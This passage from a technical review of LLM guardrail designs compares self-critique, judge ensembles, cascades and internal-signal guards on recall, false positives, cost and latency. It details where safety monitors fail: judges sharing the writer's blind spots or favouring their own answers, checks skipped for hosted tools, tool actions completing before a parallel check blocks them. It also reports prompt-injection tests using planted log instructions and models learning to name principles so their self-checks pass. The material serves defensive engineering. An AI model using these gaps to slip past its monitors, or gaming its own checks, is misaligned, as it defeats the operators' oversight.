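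Reddy and Reddy recommend checking answers with a model from a different family, but say they reused Gemma because they had limited computing power and wanted the study to be reproducible. Their results therefore can't show whether an independent judge would do better. The study also excludes deliberate attackers. Even if the false-positive rate turned out to be low, the 100% recall would apply only to one small model and ordinary diet questions. Because the sample is small, the true recall could be as low as about 93%.

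### Does a model share blind spots with its own critic?

A model can write a harmful answer because it doesn't treat the content as harmful. If Gemma treats a 1,200-calorie meal plan as ordinary diet advice, it will probably approve the plan when it checks its own answer. The check helps only if its instructions include the missing rule, as the eating-disorder policy does.

A model can also write something that it would call harmful if asked. This is the main argument for self-critique, and the results of Mariaccia and colleagues suggest that it happens often. Phute and colleagues suggest that it may happen because a model that has begun a compliant answer tends to continue complying. A new call that contains only the finished text removes that pressure.

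Bell and colleagues similarly argue that models are better at spotting violations in their answers than at avoiding them. Their results fit this claim, but some of the improvement could come from having a second attempt. They also report that models trained on the revised answers sometimes did worse when put back into the procedure. They suggest that such a model may learn to mention the principles by name, so that its own check passes answers that only sound compliant.

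The clearest example of a judge sharing the writer's error comes from programming. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge programs written by Claude Sonnet 5. On a task about merging ranges of numbers, Opus accepted 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another, and every program it accepted was faulty. Opus found the faulty line and described what the line did, but cited it as a reason for a perfect score. When Opus wrote the program itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts, and its versions contained variants of the same misconception.

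The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the program correctly in all three attempts. As a judge, it wrongly accepted only 4 of 96 programs. A different checker can therefore help, even if it is smaller and from the same company, as long as it doesn't make the same mistake.

Asking the judge to solve the task before it sees the program did not reliably reduce wrong acceptances. It eliminated them on the number-range task, but on another task, which Opus could not solve, they rose from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75.

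Three studies outside safety suggest that stronger models are not necessarily better at judging themselves:

- In audio reasoning, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, compared how well six models found errors in their own reasoning and in other models' reasoning. Four did worse on their own, including the two strongest open models, and two did better. A strong model's remaining errors may simply be harder for any checker to find.
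- *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to favour their own answer when it was wrong and the alternative was right. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.
- *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that models tended to favour wrong answers that they recognised as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

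There are fewer tests on unsafe content, and their results are mixed. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), small open models judged whether answers to harmful requests were refusals. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 classified nearly all of their own family's answers as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 classified as compliance. On ten prompts with human labels, small open judges often overlooked indirect refusals, the opposite mistake. This makes it less likely that a general tendency to label answers as refusals explains the SmolLM2 and GLM-4 results, though ten prompts is a very small sample.

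*MHSafeEval* (2026) found no sign that judges favoured their own model family when assessing harmful mental-health advice, but the test is weak. It measured how often GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite agreed about the same replies, which doesn't show which judge was more lenient. The judges agreed on 60.3% of replies from GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of replies from Gemini 2.5. For five of the eight models that gave the advice, they agreed about half the time, as they would have by tossing coins.

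These tests make it plausible that a model is somewhat lenient towards its own unsafe answers, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many extra misses this causes. An operator can measure this by collecting unsafe answers the main model has written and having both that model and a different judge check them under the same policy. The test should also include harmless answers, because otherwise a stricter judge will look better even if it wrongly flags them.

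When a model writes its answer and verdict in a single call, the verdict is probably least protected against the errors that affected the answer, because the model still has both the prompt and the answer in its context. A separate call can leave out the user's prompt, including any wording that misled the model. None of the studies above compares the two forms on adversarial prompts, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown.

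### Waiting for the verdict

If a model has to check its finished answer, the user can't see the answer as it is being written. When the model writes the answer and then the verdict in a single call, the user in the earlier example waits more than 3,000 ms for the first words instead of 400 ms. Putting the verdict first would shorten the wait, but the model would then be judging text it hadn't written yet.

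*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a compromise that requires special training. In a single call, the model summarizes its intended answer, checks the summary, and then writes the answer. An application could hide the summary and the check and display the answer live. However, the check would cover only the summary, so it could miss harmful details that the model adds in the full answer.

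The application must block a request when it can't read the verdict, and most requests blocked this way are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe and 1% of verdicts are unreadable, unreadable verdicts cause it to block about 99 harmless requests. It could ask again before blocking, but a retry costs more in the single-call form, where the model has to write the whole answer again, than in the two-call form, where it repeats only the short verdict.

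Format errors are also easier to prevent when the model checks its answer in a second call. Phute and colleagues suggest restricting the words the model can choose from so that it must reply "yes" or "no". If the model gives its answer and verdict in a single call, that restriction can apply only after the answer ends. Keeping the answer outside the JSON at least prevents the answer's punctuation from making the verdict unreadable.

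A readable "safe" verdict can still be wrong, so the application in Reddy and Reddy's design scans the finished answer for forbidden words and numbers even after the model approves it. If the scan finds any, the application refuses or escalates the request. The scan needs no model call, and it would stop a calorie target on the forbidden list even if the model considered the meal plan harmless.

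## Running several checks in parallel

An operator who doesn't trust any single check can run several at once and combine their verdicts, but each added judge model means another paid call on every request. The operator can also start a check and the main model at the same time, or use one model that returns several verdicts in a single pass.

### Rules for combining verdicts

The strictest rule, which Traefik's gateway uses, blocks a request if any check flags it. A majority vote blocks a request if more than half of the checks flag it. A weighted-score rule multiplies each check's score by a weight, adds the results and blocks the request if the total exceeds a threshold.

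Suppose three checks each have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and their errors are independent. Under the any-objects rule, an unsafe prompt gets through only if all three checks miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so recall is 99.2%. A harmless prompt gets through only if all three pass it, which happens 94.1% of the time (0.98³), so the false-positive rate is 5.9%. For n such checks with recall R and false-positive rate F:

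recall = 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

After three checks, recall can hardly improve, but the false-positive rate keeps rising and reaches 9.6% with five. An operator who ran a separate check for each of Llama Guard's fourteen categories, each with a 2% false-positive rate, would block about a quarter of all harmless requests.

A majority vote of the same three checks has a recall of 89.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.12%, so it beats a single check on both. That result depends heavily on the checks being independent, which they rarely are in practice. Small classifiers are often trained on the same public datasets, and judge models can make the same errors even when they come from different developers.

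The table shows what happens to 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe, if the checks share some errors. In this invented case, all three checks miss the same 10 unsafe prompts and block the same 99 harmless ones. Their other errors are independent, and each check alone still has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| Rule | Unsafe caught, independent errors | Harmless blocked, independent errors | Unsafe caught, shared errors | Harmless blocked, shared errors |
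|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 80 | 198 | 80 | 198 |
| Block if any objects | 99 | 582 | 90 | 393 |
| Block if two of three object | 90 | 12 | 87 | 102 |

When the checks share errors, the any-objects rule catches 90 unsafe prompts, compared with 99 when their errors are independent. Adding more checks with the same blind spot would not help. The rule also blocks fewer harmless prompts, because the checks' objections overlap. The majority vote catches almost as many unsafe prompts as it would with independent errors, but it blocks more than eight times as many harmless ones.

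An operator can measure how often two checks miss the same prompts by running both on one set of unsafe prompts. Of every 20 prompts that the first check misses, a second check with 80% recall would miss 4 if its errors were independent of the first's. In the example with shared errors, the second check would miss 11.

Comparing the group's 99.2% recall with a single check's 80% is also a little unfair, because the group blocks nearly three times as many harmless requests. A single check with a lower threshold might perform about as well. To keep the group's false-positive rate at 2%, the operator would have to set each check's threshold for a rate of about 0.67%, which lowers each check's recall.

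Voting makes sense only among checks that look for the same thing. If one check looks for prompt injection, another for violent content and a third for off-topic questions, a majority vote would pass an injection that only the first check can detect. Such a group needs to block a prompt if any check flags it, and its recall for each kind of unsafe prompt is then roughly that of the check designed for that kind.

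The rule for combining checks also affects how long requests wait. An any-objects rule can block a request at the first objection, but it can't pass one until every check has finished. Since most requests pass, one slow or overloaded check delays nearly all traffic. A majority vote of three can stop as soon as two checks agree. With the earlier example times of 40, 500 and 1,500 ms, the vote would often finish after 500 ms, while the any-objects rule would take the full 1,500 ms to pass a request.

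A check can also fail to return a verdict. Suppose a request is blocked if any of three checks objects, and a check that returns no verdict counts as an objection (fail-closed). If each check independently fails on 1% of requests, the group blocks about 3% of requests for that reason alone. OpenAI's Guardrails library by default treats a check that fails to run as not triggered, so the same failure leaves only two checks screening the request. Users don't notice this, so the operator has to look for it in the error log.

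### The GovTech mixtures

GovTech's study of judge models also tested weighted scores. Le and colleagues combined five of their judges in every possible pair, triple and group of four. Each judge's verdict and confidence become a score sᵢ from 0 to 1, and each judge has a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The application blocks the prompt if:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ > threshold

Suppose GPT-5.1 has a weight of 0.6, GPT-5 mini has 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. GPT-5 mini scores a prompt 1.0, a confident verdict that it is an attack. If GPT-5.1 scores the prompt 0.4, a low-confidence verdict that it is safe, the total is 0.64 and the application blocks it. If GPT-5.1 scores it 0, a confident verdict that it is safe, the total is 0.4 and the prompt passes. An application can therefore weight its judges so that one overrules another only when the other has low confidence.

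The researchers searched a grid of weights and thresholds for the highest F1. A coarse grid can be enough, because two judges with six possible scores each produce only 36 combinations, and many different weights divide those 36 in the same way. (The paper's example of two equivalent settings is wrong, since they disagree when the judges score 0.4 and 1.0, but the general point holds.) To avoid testing on the prompts used for tuning, they chose the weights on four-fifths of the data and measured F1 on the remaining fifth. They repeated this with each fifth held out in turn and averaged the results.

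The table shows some of the results. The last column is the average delay of the slowest judge in each group when it runs alone, so the real wait would be slightly longer.

| Judges | F1 | Change from best smaller group | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.880 | – | 4.0 s |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | 0.896 | +0.016 | 4.0 s |
| GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.887 | +0.024 | 5.9 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.835 | −0.028 | 5.9 s |
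| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 | +0.005 | 5.9 s |
| The same three and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.899 | −0.003 | 5.9 s |

Four of the ten pairs of checks outperformed the better check in the pair. Only two of the ten triples outperformed the best pair within them, and all five groups of four did worse than the best triple within them.

These differences are small. If the number of wrongful blocks stays the same, the gain from 0.880 to 0.896 means catching about four more of the 159 attacks. Le and colleagues give no margin of error, and the best of ten pairs will usually look better than it is, because picking the highest score favors lucky results. One or two prompts could also account for their finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the weaker judge on its own, improved GPT-5.1 slightly while Gemini 3 Flash made it slightly worse.

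The researchers attribute the losses to added judges, which they say often bring conflicting signals. This can't fully explain the losses, because the search could give an unhelpful judge a weight close to zero. A larger group should therefore do at least about as well as its best members on the prompts used for tuning. It probably did worse on the remaining prompts because the search had more weights to adjust and only about 127 attacks to learn from, so it fitted chance patterns in the data. An operator with thousands of labelled prompts might lose less by adding a judge, though the study can't show whether they would gain much.

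For 10,000 requests, the best pair of judges makes 20,000 calls and the best triple makes 30,000. The third judge adds 0.005 to F1 and nearly two seconds to the wait. Le and colleagues suggest using the best pair to label data offline, where nobody is waiting. GovTech's live service uses a single judge.

The study did not test the any-objects rule, under which one judge's objection is enough to block a prompt. Its single-judge results show that pairing GPT-5.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 under this rule would have blocked at least 28 harmless prompts, because Haiku blocked that many on its own.

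### A check that runs beside the main model

OpenAI's agent-building kit starts a check at the same time as the main model to hide the check's delay. Developers can instead choose a blocking check, which has to finish before the model starts.

The default wastes main-model tokens on blocked requests, but the waste is small on ordinary traffic. The guard in the earlier precision example blocks 293 of 10,000 requests when 1% are unsafe. If its verdict takes 1,500 ms, and the main model starts writing at 400 ms and finishes at 3,000 ms, the model has written about 42% of its answer when the request is blocked. The wasted text equals about 124 full answers, just over 1% of the total, plus the input tokens of all 293 requests. In exchange, the other 9,707 requests finish 1,500 ms sooner. If half the traffic were unsafe, for instance during a sustained attack, the waste would equal about 2,050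 answers.

Tool use is a better reason to choose a blocking check. If the main model can cancel orders, it may cancel one after one second, half a second before the check returns its verdict. The application then blocks the answer and reports that it stopped the request, but the order has already been cancelled. This failure appears only in the log, as a tool action timestamped before the block. Operators who run checks in parallel with the main model should count the blocked requests in which a tool had already acted.

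OpenAI also warns in its current documentation that the kit's checks don't run everywhere. An agent is a main model that can use tools, and a developer can chain several. Prompt checks run only for the first agent in the chain, and answer checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises putting a check next to any tool that changes something, where it can examine the proposed action and reject it before the tool runs. The developer can also have the run pause until a person approves or rejects the action.

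These tool checks cover functions the developer has written, but according to OpenAI's JavaScript guide, they don't apply to hosted tools or to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. For those tools, a developer would need approvals or some other control, because a check that runs in parallel with the main model can't stop an action taken before the check finishes.

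An application could also let the main model write while the check runs but hold every tool call until the check finishes. Harmless requests that need no tool would keep the full time saving. Requests that need a tool would wait only if the main model reached the tool call before the check finished. Tools that only look something up could run immediately, unless the lookup is sensitive.

Developers should test sample code before relying on it. The JavaScript guide's example is meant to refuse mathematics homework, but its condition is reversed, so it refuses every other request instead. The example in the newer documentation has the correct condition. Both examples let a request continue when the verdict is missing, so neither fails closed. Both also use the blocking setting, which isn't the default.

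### Several verdicts in one pass

Judge models such as Llama Guard cover many categories in one call, but they use output tokens to write their verdicts. An encoder, a model that reads text and outputs numbers rather than words, can score all the categories together.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder of this kind from Fastino Labs. It has 0.3 billion parameters and can judge whether a prompt or an answer is safe, whether the answer is a refusal, which of 14 categories of harm apply, and which of 11 kinds of adversarial technique the prompt uses.

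The input lists the names of the tasks and their possible labels in words, with a marker before each label, followed by the text to check. The encoder processes the whole input at once, so the numbers it computes at each marker reflect both the label and the text. A small network turns these numbers into a score for each label. For a safe-or-unsafe question, the guard picks the higher-scoring label. For categories of harm, it picks every label that scores at least 0.5. Adding a category makes the input slightly longer but doesn't require another pass through the encoder.

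On five collections of prompts, GLiGuard had an average F1 of 0.877, compared with 0.894 for PolyGuard, the best of six larger guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters. On answers it scored 0.827, second to Qwen3Guard's 0.841. It did much worse on the answers in XSTest, a collection designed to expose wrongful blocks, scoring 0.743 compared with WildGuard's 0.947. Zaratiana and colleagues say its sensitivity to harmless trigger words needs improvement.

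GLiGuard, an encoder, took 26 ms for a short text and 73 ms for a long one, while the larger Qwen3Guard took 426 and 486 ms. That gap probably overstates the advantage of an encoder. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took only 85 ms for the short text because it writes a single "yes" or "no". Much of Qwen3Guard's delay therefore comes from the length of its output. The smaller Qwen3Guard also processed no more texts per second in batches of 16 than one at a time, which suggests that the software was not using the batches. The larger Qwen3Guard took 190 ms in tests by Waibl and colleagues.

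The researchers combine GLiGuard's separate verdicts with an any-objects rule, under which any single verdict can block a prompt. The table shows the F1 for prompts as the number of verdicts that can trigger a block increases.

| Verdicts that can block | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 0.730 | 0.857 | 0.934 | 0.958 | 0.874 | 0.870 |
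| Safety or harm category | 0.690 | 0.852 | 0.977 | 0.990 | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| Safety or adversarial technique | 0.703 | 0.845 | 0.956 | 0.985 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| Any of the three | 0.669 | 0.844 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.874 | 0.873 |

The extra verdicts improve results on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where most prompts are clearly harmful or adversarial, but worsen them on OpenAI Moderation, which has more borderline prompts. The researchers attribute the loss to false positives. The average improves only slightly, and it gives the two harmful collections far more weight than such prompts would have in ordinary traffic. On a service where 1% of prompts are unsafe, the safety verdict alone might well be the best setting.

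The small gains also fit the earlier point about shared errors. One model produces all the verdicts in a single pass over the text, so they are unlikely to be independent. Zaratiana and colleagues chose the "safety or harm category" rule because it had the highest average on these collections, so the headline score of 0.877 is slightly inflated. They also trained GLiGuard on WildGuard's training data, so the WildGuard column measures performance on prompts similar to those in training.

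An operator can drop any of the tasks by leaving its labels out of the input, but adding the name of a new category may not be enough for the guard to recognise it. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) leaves tests of other sets of categories for future work, and the guard's training labels for harm and adversarial technique came from GPT-4.1 rather than from people. The paper also discusses a variant for long or frequently changing lists of labels that encodes the labels separately from the text, so that an application can store the encoded labels and reuse them.

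A single pass doesn't have to wait for a slow check, so its main failure is wrongful blocks, which increase with each category the operator turns on. Recording which verdict triggered each block lets the operator find the category responsible and raise its threshold or turn it off.

### Reading the main model's internal signals

A guard can avoid a separate model almost entirely by reusing numbers the main model already computes. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG team, does this. While the main model reads the prompt, PGuard copies the model's internal numbers at several layers, combines them using learned weights and passes the result to a small classifier, which scores 29 categories of risk. PGuard classifies the prompt this way before the answer begins, then keeps scoring as the main model writes, every ten tokens by default in the team's tests. The application can stop the answer as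 soon as any category crosses its threshold.

PGuard has three versions. One judges each position in the text separately, and the other two keep a memory of earlier text, one in a small recurrent network and the other as moving averages. The memory helps mainly with answers. With Qwen3.5-9B as the main model, the recurrent version's F1 on answers was 0.860, compared with 0.795 for the version without memory.

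The team measured the load on a fully occupied GPU, relative to running the main model alone. On text, the load was 1.036 times as high with the recurrent version and up to 2.7 times as high with a second large guard model. The time to the first word increased by less than 3.6% in every published measurement, so a user who would have waited 400 ms waits at most about 14 ms longer. The 2.7 figure will not apply to every service because it depends on the relative sizes of the two models. A guard with 8 billion parameters is nearly as large as a main model with 9 billion, but it should add proportionally much less load to one with 122 billion.

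The next table compares two versions of PGuard with separate guards. Look-alikes are harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones. The last column covers WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations that the team counts as harmless.

| Guard | F1, prompts | F1, answers | Look-alike prompts blocked | WildChat prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard, recurrent, on Qwen3.5-9B | 0.836 | 0.860 | 13.7% | 7.0% |
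| PGuard, moving averages, on Qwen3-8B | 0.827 | 0.858 | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger version | 0.814 | 0.866 | 10.3% | 13.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.833 | 0.881 | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| WildGuard | 0.810 | 0.816 | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The team summarises the trade-off by comparing the recurrent version, which averages 0.848 over prompts and answers, with Qwen3Guard, which averages 0.840. YuFeng-XGuard, a separate guard that writes out its reasoning, averages 0.857 by the same calculation. PGuard is therefore close to the best separate guards at a small fraction of their cost, but the version with the best text score also blocks more than one in eight harmless look-alikes.

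On two fixed collections of adversarial prompts, the moving-average version of PGuard on Qwen3-8B had an average F1 of 0.946, compared with 0.972 for YuFeng-XGuard and 0.928 for Qwen3Guard. These scores don't show how many adversarial prompts PGuard catches at a very low false-positive rate. This omission matters because the internal-signal guards that Tehabsim and colleagues examined did far worse at such a rate than their AUROC suggested.

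Of the unsafe answers that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text and 92.3% within the first fifth. For the remaining 8% or so, a user reading the text live would have seen at least a fifth of the harmful answer before it stopped. Some early flags may reflect the prompt rather than the answer, because PGuard's running memory already contains the prompt when the answer starts. When PGuard wrongly flags a harmless answer, the user also sees it break off partway.

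Most customers of hosted models can't use PGuard because, like some other guards, it needs access to the model's internals. The team also trains PGuard separately for each main model. An operator who replaces the main model without retraining the guard may get no error message, only scores that no longer fit the thresholds. Running a fixed set of harmless and unsafe prompts after every model update would reveal the change in scores.

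## Running checks in sequence

Sequential checks can form a fixed chain or a cascade. In a fixed chain, such as Cloudera's, a request passes only after every check has run. In a cascade, a cheap check decides whether a more expensive one runs at all. A fixed chain that stops at the first check to flag a request has the same recall and false-positive rate as parallel checks that block a request if any of them flags it. It saves calls only on blocked requests, so the order of the checks barely affects the total cost. A cascade saves calls on harmless requests, which are most of the traffic, but some unsafe prompts never reach the more accurate check.

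### What a cascade costs

If the first check costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂ and the escalation rate is e, the mean cost per request is:

c₁ + e × c₂

Running the checks in sequence costs less than running the second check on everything only if e, the share of requests the first check escalates, is below 1 − c₁/c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs per request of the first and second checks. If the first check costs a third as much as the second, it saves money when it escalates fewer than two thirds of requests. If it costs 90% as much, it has to escalate fewer than a tenth.

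The same formula gives the mean delay. With the 40 ms classifier and 1,500 ms judge from the earlier example and an escalation rate of 10%, the mean is 190 ms, but users wait 40 ms for 90% of prompts and 1,540 ms for the other 10%. The median is therefore 40 ms and the 95th percentile is 1,540 ms, so a published median can completely leave out the delay from the second check.

The escalation rate depends on how much of the traffic is unsafe. If the first check escalates whatever it flags, and unsafe prompts are rare, the escalation rate is close to that check's false-positive rate. A false alarm at this stage leads to one more call instead of a wrongful block, so the operator can tolerate many more of them. The escalation rate will usually be higher on a test set that is half unsafe than in actual use.

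### Which requests to escalate

Suppose a cascade runs a second check only on the requests that the first check flags, and blocks only those that both flag. Its recall cannot exceed the first check's, however good the second check is, because the second check never runs on the unsafe prompts that the first one missed.

If the first check outputs a score, the application can also block requests with high scores, pass those with low scores, and send only the uncertain ones in between to the judge model. The table compares the options for an invented example of 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe. A small classifier gives a high score to 60 unsafe and 20 harmless requests, a middle score to 20 unsafe and 980 harmless ones, and a low score to the rest. In each score group, the judge catches 90% of the unsafe requests it checks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

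| Rule | Unsafe caught | Harmless blocked | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge decides everything | 90 | 198 | 10,000 |
| Judge decides high scores, the rest pass | 54 | 0 | 80 |
| Judge decides high and middle scores, the rest pass | 72 | 20 | 1,080 |
| Block high scores, judge decides middle ones, the rest pass | 78 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Block high scores, judge decides the rest | 96 | 218 | 9,920 |

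Escalating the middle scores and blocking the high ones catches 24 more unsafe requests than escalating only the high scores, but it needs 920 more judge calls. Twenty unsafe requests have low scores and never reach the judge, so even a perfect judge would bring the total caught to only 80. The fixed chain in the last row doesn't have this limit, but it needs almost as many judge calls as using no classifier.

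### The NeMo Guardrails proxy

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* tests a fixed chain and cascades on the same prompts. The main model reads security logs and recommends responses, such as blocking an address. Attackers can write text that ends up in a log, so the guard has to distinguish entries that describe an attack from entries that contain instructions for the model.

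The researchers used 200 adversarial log entries and 1,000 harmless ones. They made 150 of the adversarial entries by placing prompts from three public collections in realistic logs, and the other 50 by disguising some of those prompts in four ways. The baseline was a single call asking a 14-billion-parameter model, with no guardrails, to classify the entry. They then sent the same call through a NeMo Guardrails proxy, which adds a check before the main model and another after it. The classification and both checks used the same model, running on one Apple M4 Max computer.

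| Arrangement | Recall | False-positive rate | Calls per request | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 25.0% | 0.0% | 1 | 0.31 s |
| Proxy (fixed chain) | 94.5% | 0.1% | 3.00 | 14.14 s |
| Pattern gate, then proxy | 95.0% | 0.1% | 2.88 | 14.11 s |
| Small model, then proxy if it flags the entry | 58.0% | 0.0% | 1.15 | 0.18 s |
| Small model, with the proxy confirming its "safe" verdicts | 95.0% | not given | 3.64 | not given |

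The proxy caught 189 of the 200 adversarial entries, compared with 50 for the bare model, and wrongly blocked one harmless entry. Ten of its 11 misses came from HarmBench, one of the public collections. The check before the main model caught all 189, so the check after it added nothing to recall in this test. The second check also looks for leaked personal data, which the test did not measure. Most of the improvement probably comes from the input check's more specific instructions, which explain the difference between describing an attack and containing one.

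A blocked entry took one call and a passed entry took three, yet the median delay was about 46 times the baseline. The calls must have differed greatly in duration, because three calls as long as the baseline would have taken under a second. Blocked entries took only about 0.5 seconds, so nearly all the delay on passed entries came after the input check, in the main model's reply and the output check, which the study does not time separately. The baseline was a quick classification rather than a full written answer, so an operator who adds these checks to a chatbot should not expect it to become 46 times slower.

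The 95th percentile latency rose from 0.48 to 27.41 seconds. The researchers consider the proxy suitable for incident response, where a person approves each action, but too slow for uses such as logging users in.

The researchers then tried putting checks that use less compute in front of the proxy. The pattern gate, a keyword filter that first normalises the text, caught all 50 disguised entries without a model call. But the researchers built it to undo the same four disguises they had used to make the test, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle others. The gate raised the system's recall by half a percentage point, or one more entry.

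The gate also saves fewer calls than the difference between 3.00 and 2.88 implies. Those figures count three calls for every entry that reaches the proxy, including entries the proxy blocks after one call. Counting only one call for the blocked entries gives a mean of 2.68 without the gate and 2.64 with it. Even that difference comes from a test in which one entry in six was adversarial, and the gate would save almost nothing if attacks were rarer.

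The small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds but lowered recall to 58%. It classified many adversarial entries as harmless, so they never reached the proxy. The call count and delay appear to leave out the main model's replies to entries that the small model cleared, since a mean of 1.15 calls is too low to include them. If the main model has to answer those entries too, the mean is about two calls.

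Having the proxy confirm the small model's "safe" verdicts restored recall to 95% but took 3.64 calls, exactly one more than the 2.64 that the pattern gate and proxy need without the small model. The small model's call therefore seems to have saved no other calls. The researchers conclude that a better way to reduce the delay is to reduce the computation the checks need, for instance by merging both into one call. However, a merged check would have to run after the main model, so blocking a request would no longer avoid the main model's call.

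### Asking a second judge to confirm a block

A cascade that sends only flagged requests to a second check is more useful when the first check catches nearly all unsafe requests but also blocks too many harmless ones. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, tested this on judges that decide whether an AI agent's tool call fits its assigned task. The main test has 457 malicious and 464 harmless tool calls, in Chinese and in an English machine translation. Each table cell below gives the Chinese result first, then the English one.

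| Judge or cascade | Recall | False-positive rate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% / 95.0% | 34.1% / 23.7% | 1.98 s / 2.17 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% / 95.4% | 3.2% / 12.3% | 1.02 s / 1.13 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2% / 98.5% | 9.7% / 20.1% | 0.88 s / 1.16 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% / 92.6% | 1.9% / 6.7% | 2.78 s / 3.00 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 95.6% / 94.7% | 6.0% / 9.7% | 2.66 s / 2.98 s |

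If 1% of 10,000 tool calls were malicious, Qwen3.5-9B alone would wrongly block nearly 3,400 harmless ones, based on its error rates in Chinese. Having GPT-4o-mini confirm each block would reduce the wrongful blocks to about 190 but let through four or five more malicious calls.

GPT-4o-mini alone is a fairer comparison for the cascade. The cascade has fewer false positives, but its recall is 1 to 3 points lower and it takes well over twice as long. Its first judge, Qwen3.5-9B, is slower than its second, so the cascade improves precision but saves no time. The delays also reflect a test in which half the tool calls were malicious and the first judge escalated about 60% of all calls. If 1% were malicious, it would escalate about 24% to 35%. The median delay would then be close to the two seconds Qwen3.5-9B takes alone, which is still slower than GPT-4o-mini.

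Ge sped up the slow first judge, Qwen3.5-9B, by limiting its reply to 10 tokens instead of 50. This cut its median delay on the Chinese set from 1.98 to 0.30 seconds, while recall fell only from 96.5% to 96.3%. By the formula above, a cascade starting with this faster judge would take roughly 0.6 seconds on average in ordinary traffic, less than GPT-4o-mini takes alone.

Ge measured the cascades' delays in actual runs, but calculated their recall and false-positive rates afterwards by combining the two judges' separate verdicts. That should give the right rates as long as the second judge doesn't see the first one's verdict. The attackers in the test did not adapt to the judges.

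The first check in a confirming cascade can be a statistical test rather than a language model. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses the main model's uncertainty. As the model processes a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread, so higher entropy means greater uncertainty. The detector adds up how far the entropy rises above its usual level in the application's fixed instructions, and calls Llama Guard only if the running total crosses a threshold.

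The researchers tested this on 17,297 prompts, 724 of them adversarial. The detector avoided 42% of calls to the first version of Llama Guard and 34% of calls to the second, with about the same F1 as running the guard on every prompt. These are the largest savings among settings whose F1 is the same to two decimal places. At the threshold with the highest exact F1, the savings were 22% and 17%. Even with the larger savings, about 60% of prompts still escalate to the guard, so the mean cost is fairly close to that of a fixed chain.

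The detector also targets only one family of adversarial prompts, requests to which an automated method has appended text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that plainly malicious requests have about the same entropy as ordinary ones, so the detector would tend to clear them before they reached Llama Guard, which is good at recognising them. The test doesn't measure this loss because all its unsafe prompts contain appended text. The method also needs the main model's token probabilities, which some hosted services don't provide.

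### Escalating uncertain cases

Escalating uncertain requests works only if the first check is uncertain about the prompts it gets wrong. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how escalation can fail in GuardChain, a cascade of a keyword filter, a small classifier that runs on a CPU, and a small neural network that runs on a GPU. The CPU classifier gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1. The application blocks scores above 0.65, passes scores below 0.35 and sends the rest to the GPU stage. The uncertainty margin is the distance from 0.5 to either limit, here 0.15.

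The researchers tested it on 5,924 prompts from the same collections as the training data, and on 3,296 from five other collections.

| Arrangement | F1, familiar | Mean delay, familiar | F1, unfamiliar | Mean delay, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU classifier alone | 0.968 | 49 ms | 0.412 | 49 ms |
| GPU model alone | 0.960 | 24 ms | 0.981 | 24 ms |
| Full cascade | 0.911 | 33 ms | 0.573 | 43 ms |

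On familiar prompts, the cascade escalated only 1.9% of requests to the GPU, but its F1 was lower than that of its CPU classifier alone. The keyword filter probably caused the drop, because it decided about 18% of the prompts before they could reach the classifier. F1 was already down to 0.909 with just the filter and the classifier.

On unfamiliar prompts, the cascade escalated 20.3% of requests, and adding the GPU stage raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573. The first two stages alone would have let through 2,307 of the 3,196 unsafe prompts, or 72%. Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 as too confidently misjudged to escalate, but the GPU stage caught 397 of them, so about 1,910, or 60% of the unsafe prompts, got through. The CPU classifier relies on word and character patterns from its training data. When a prompt contains few of the patterns it associates with attacks, the classifier confidently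 labels it "safe" instead of giving an uncertain score.

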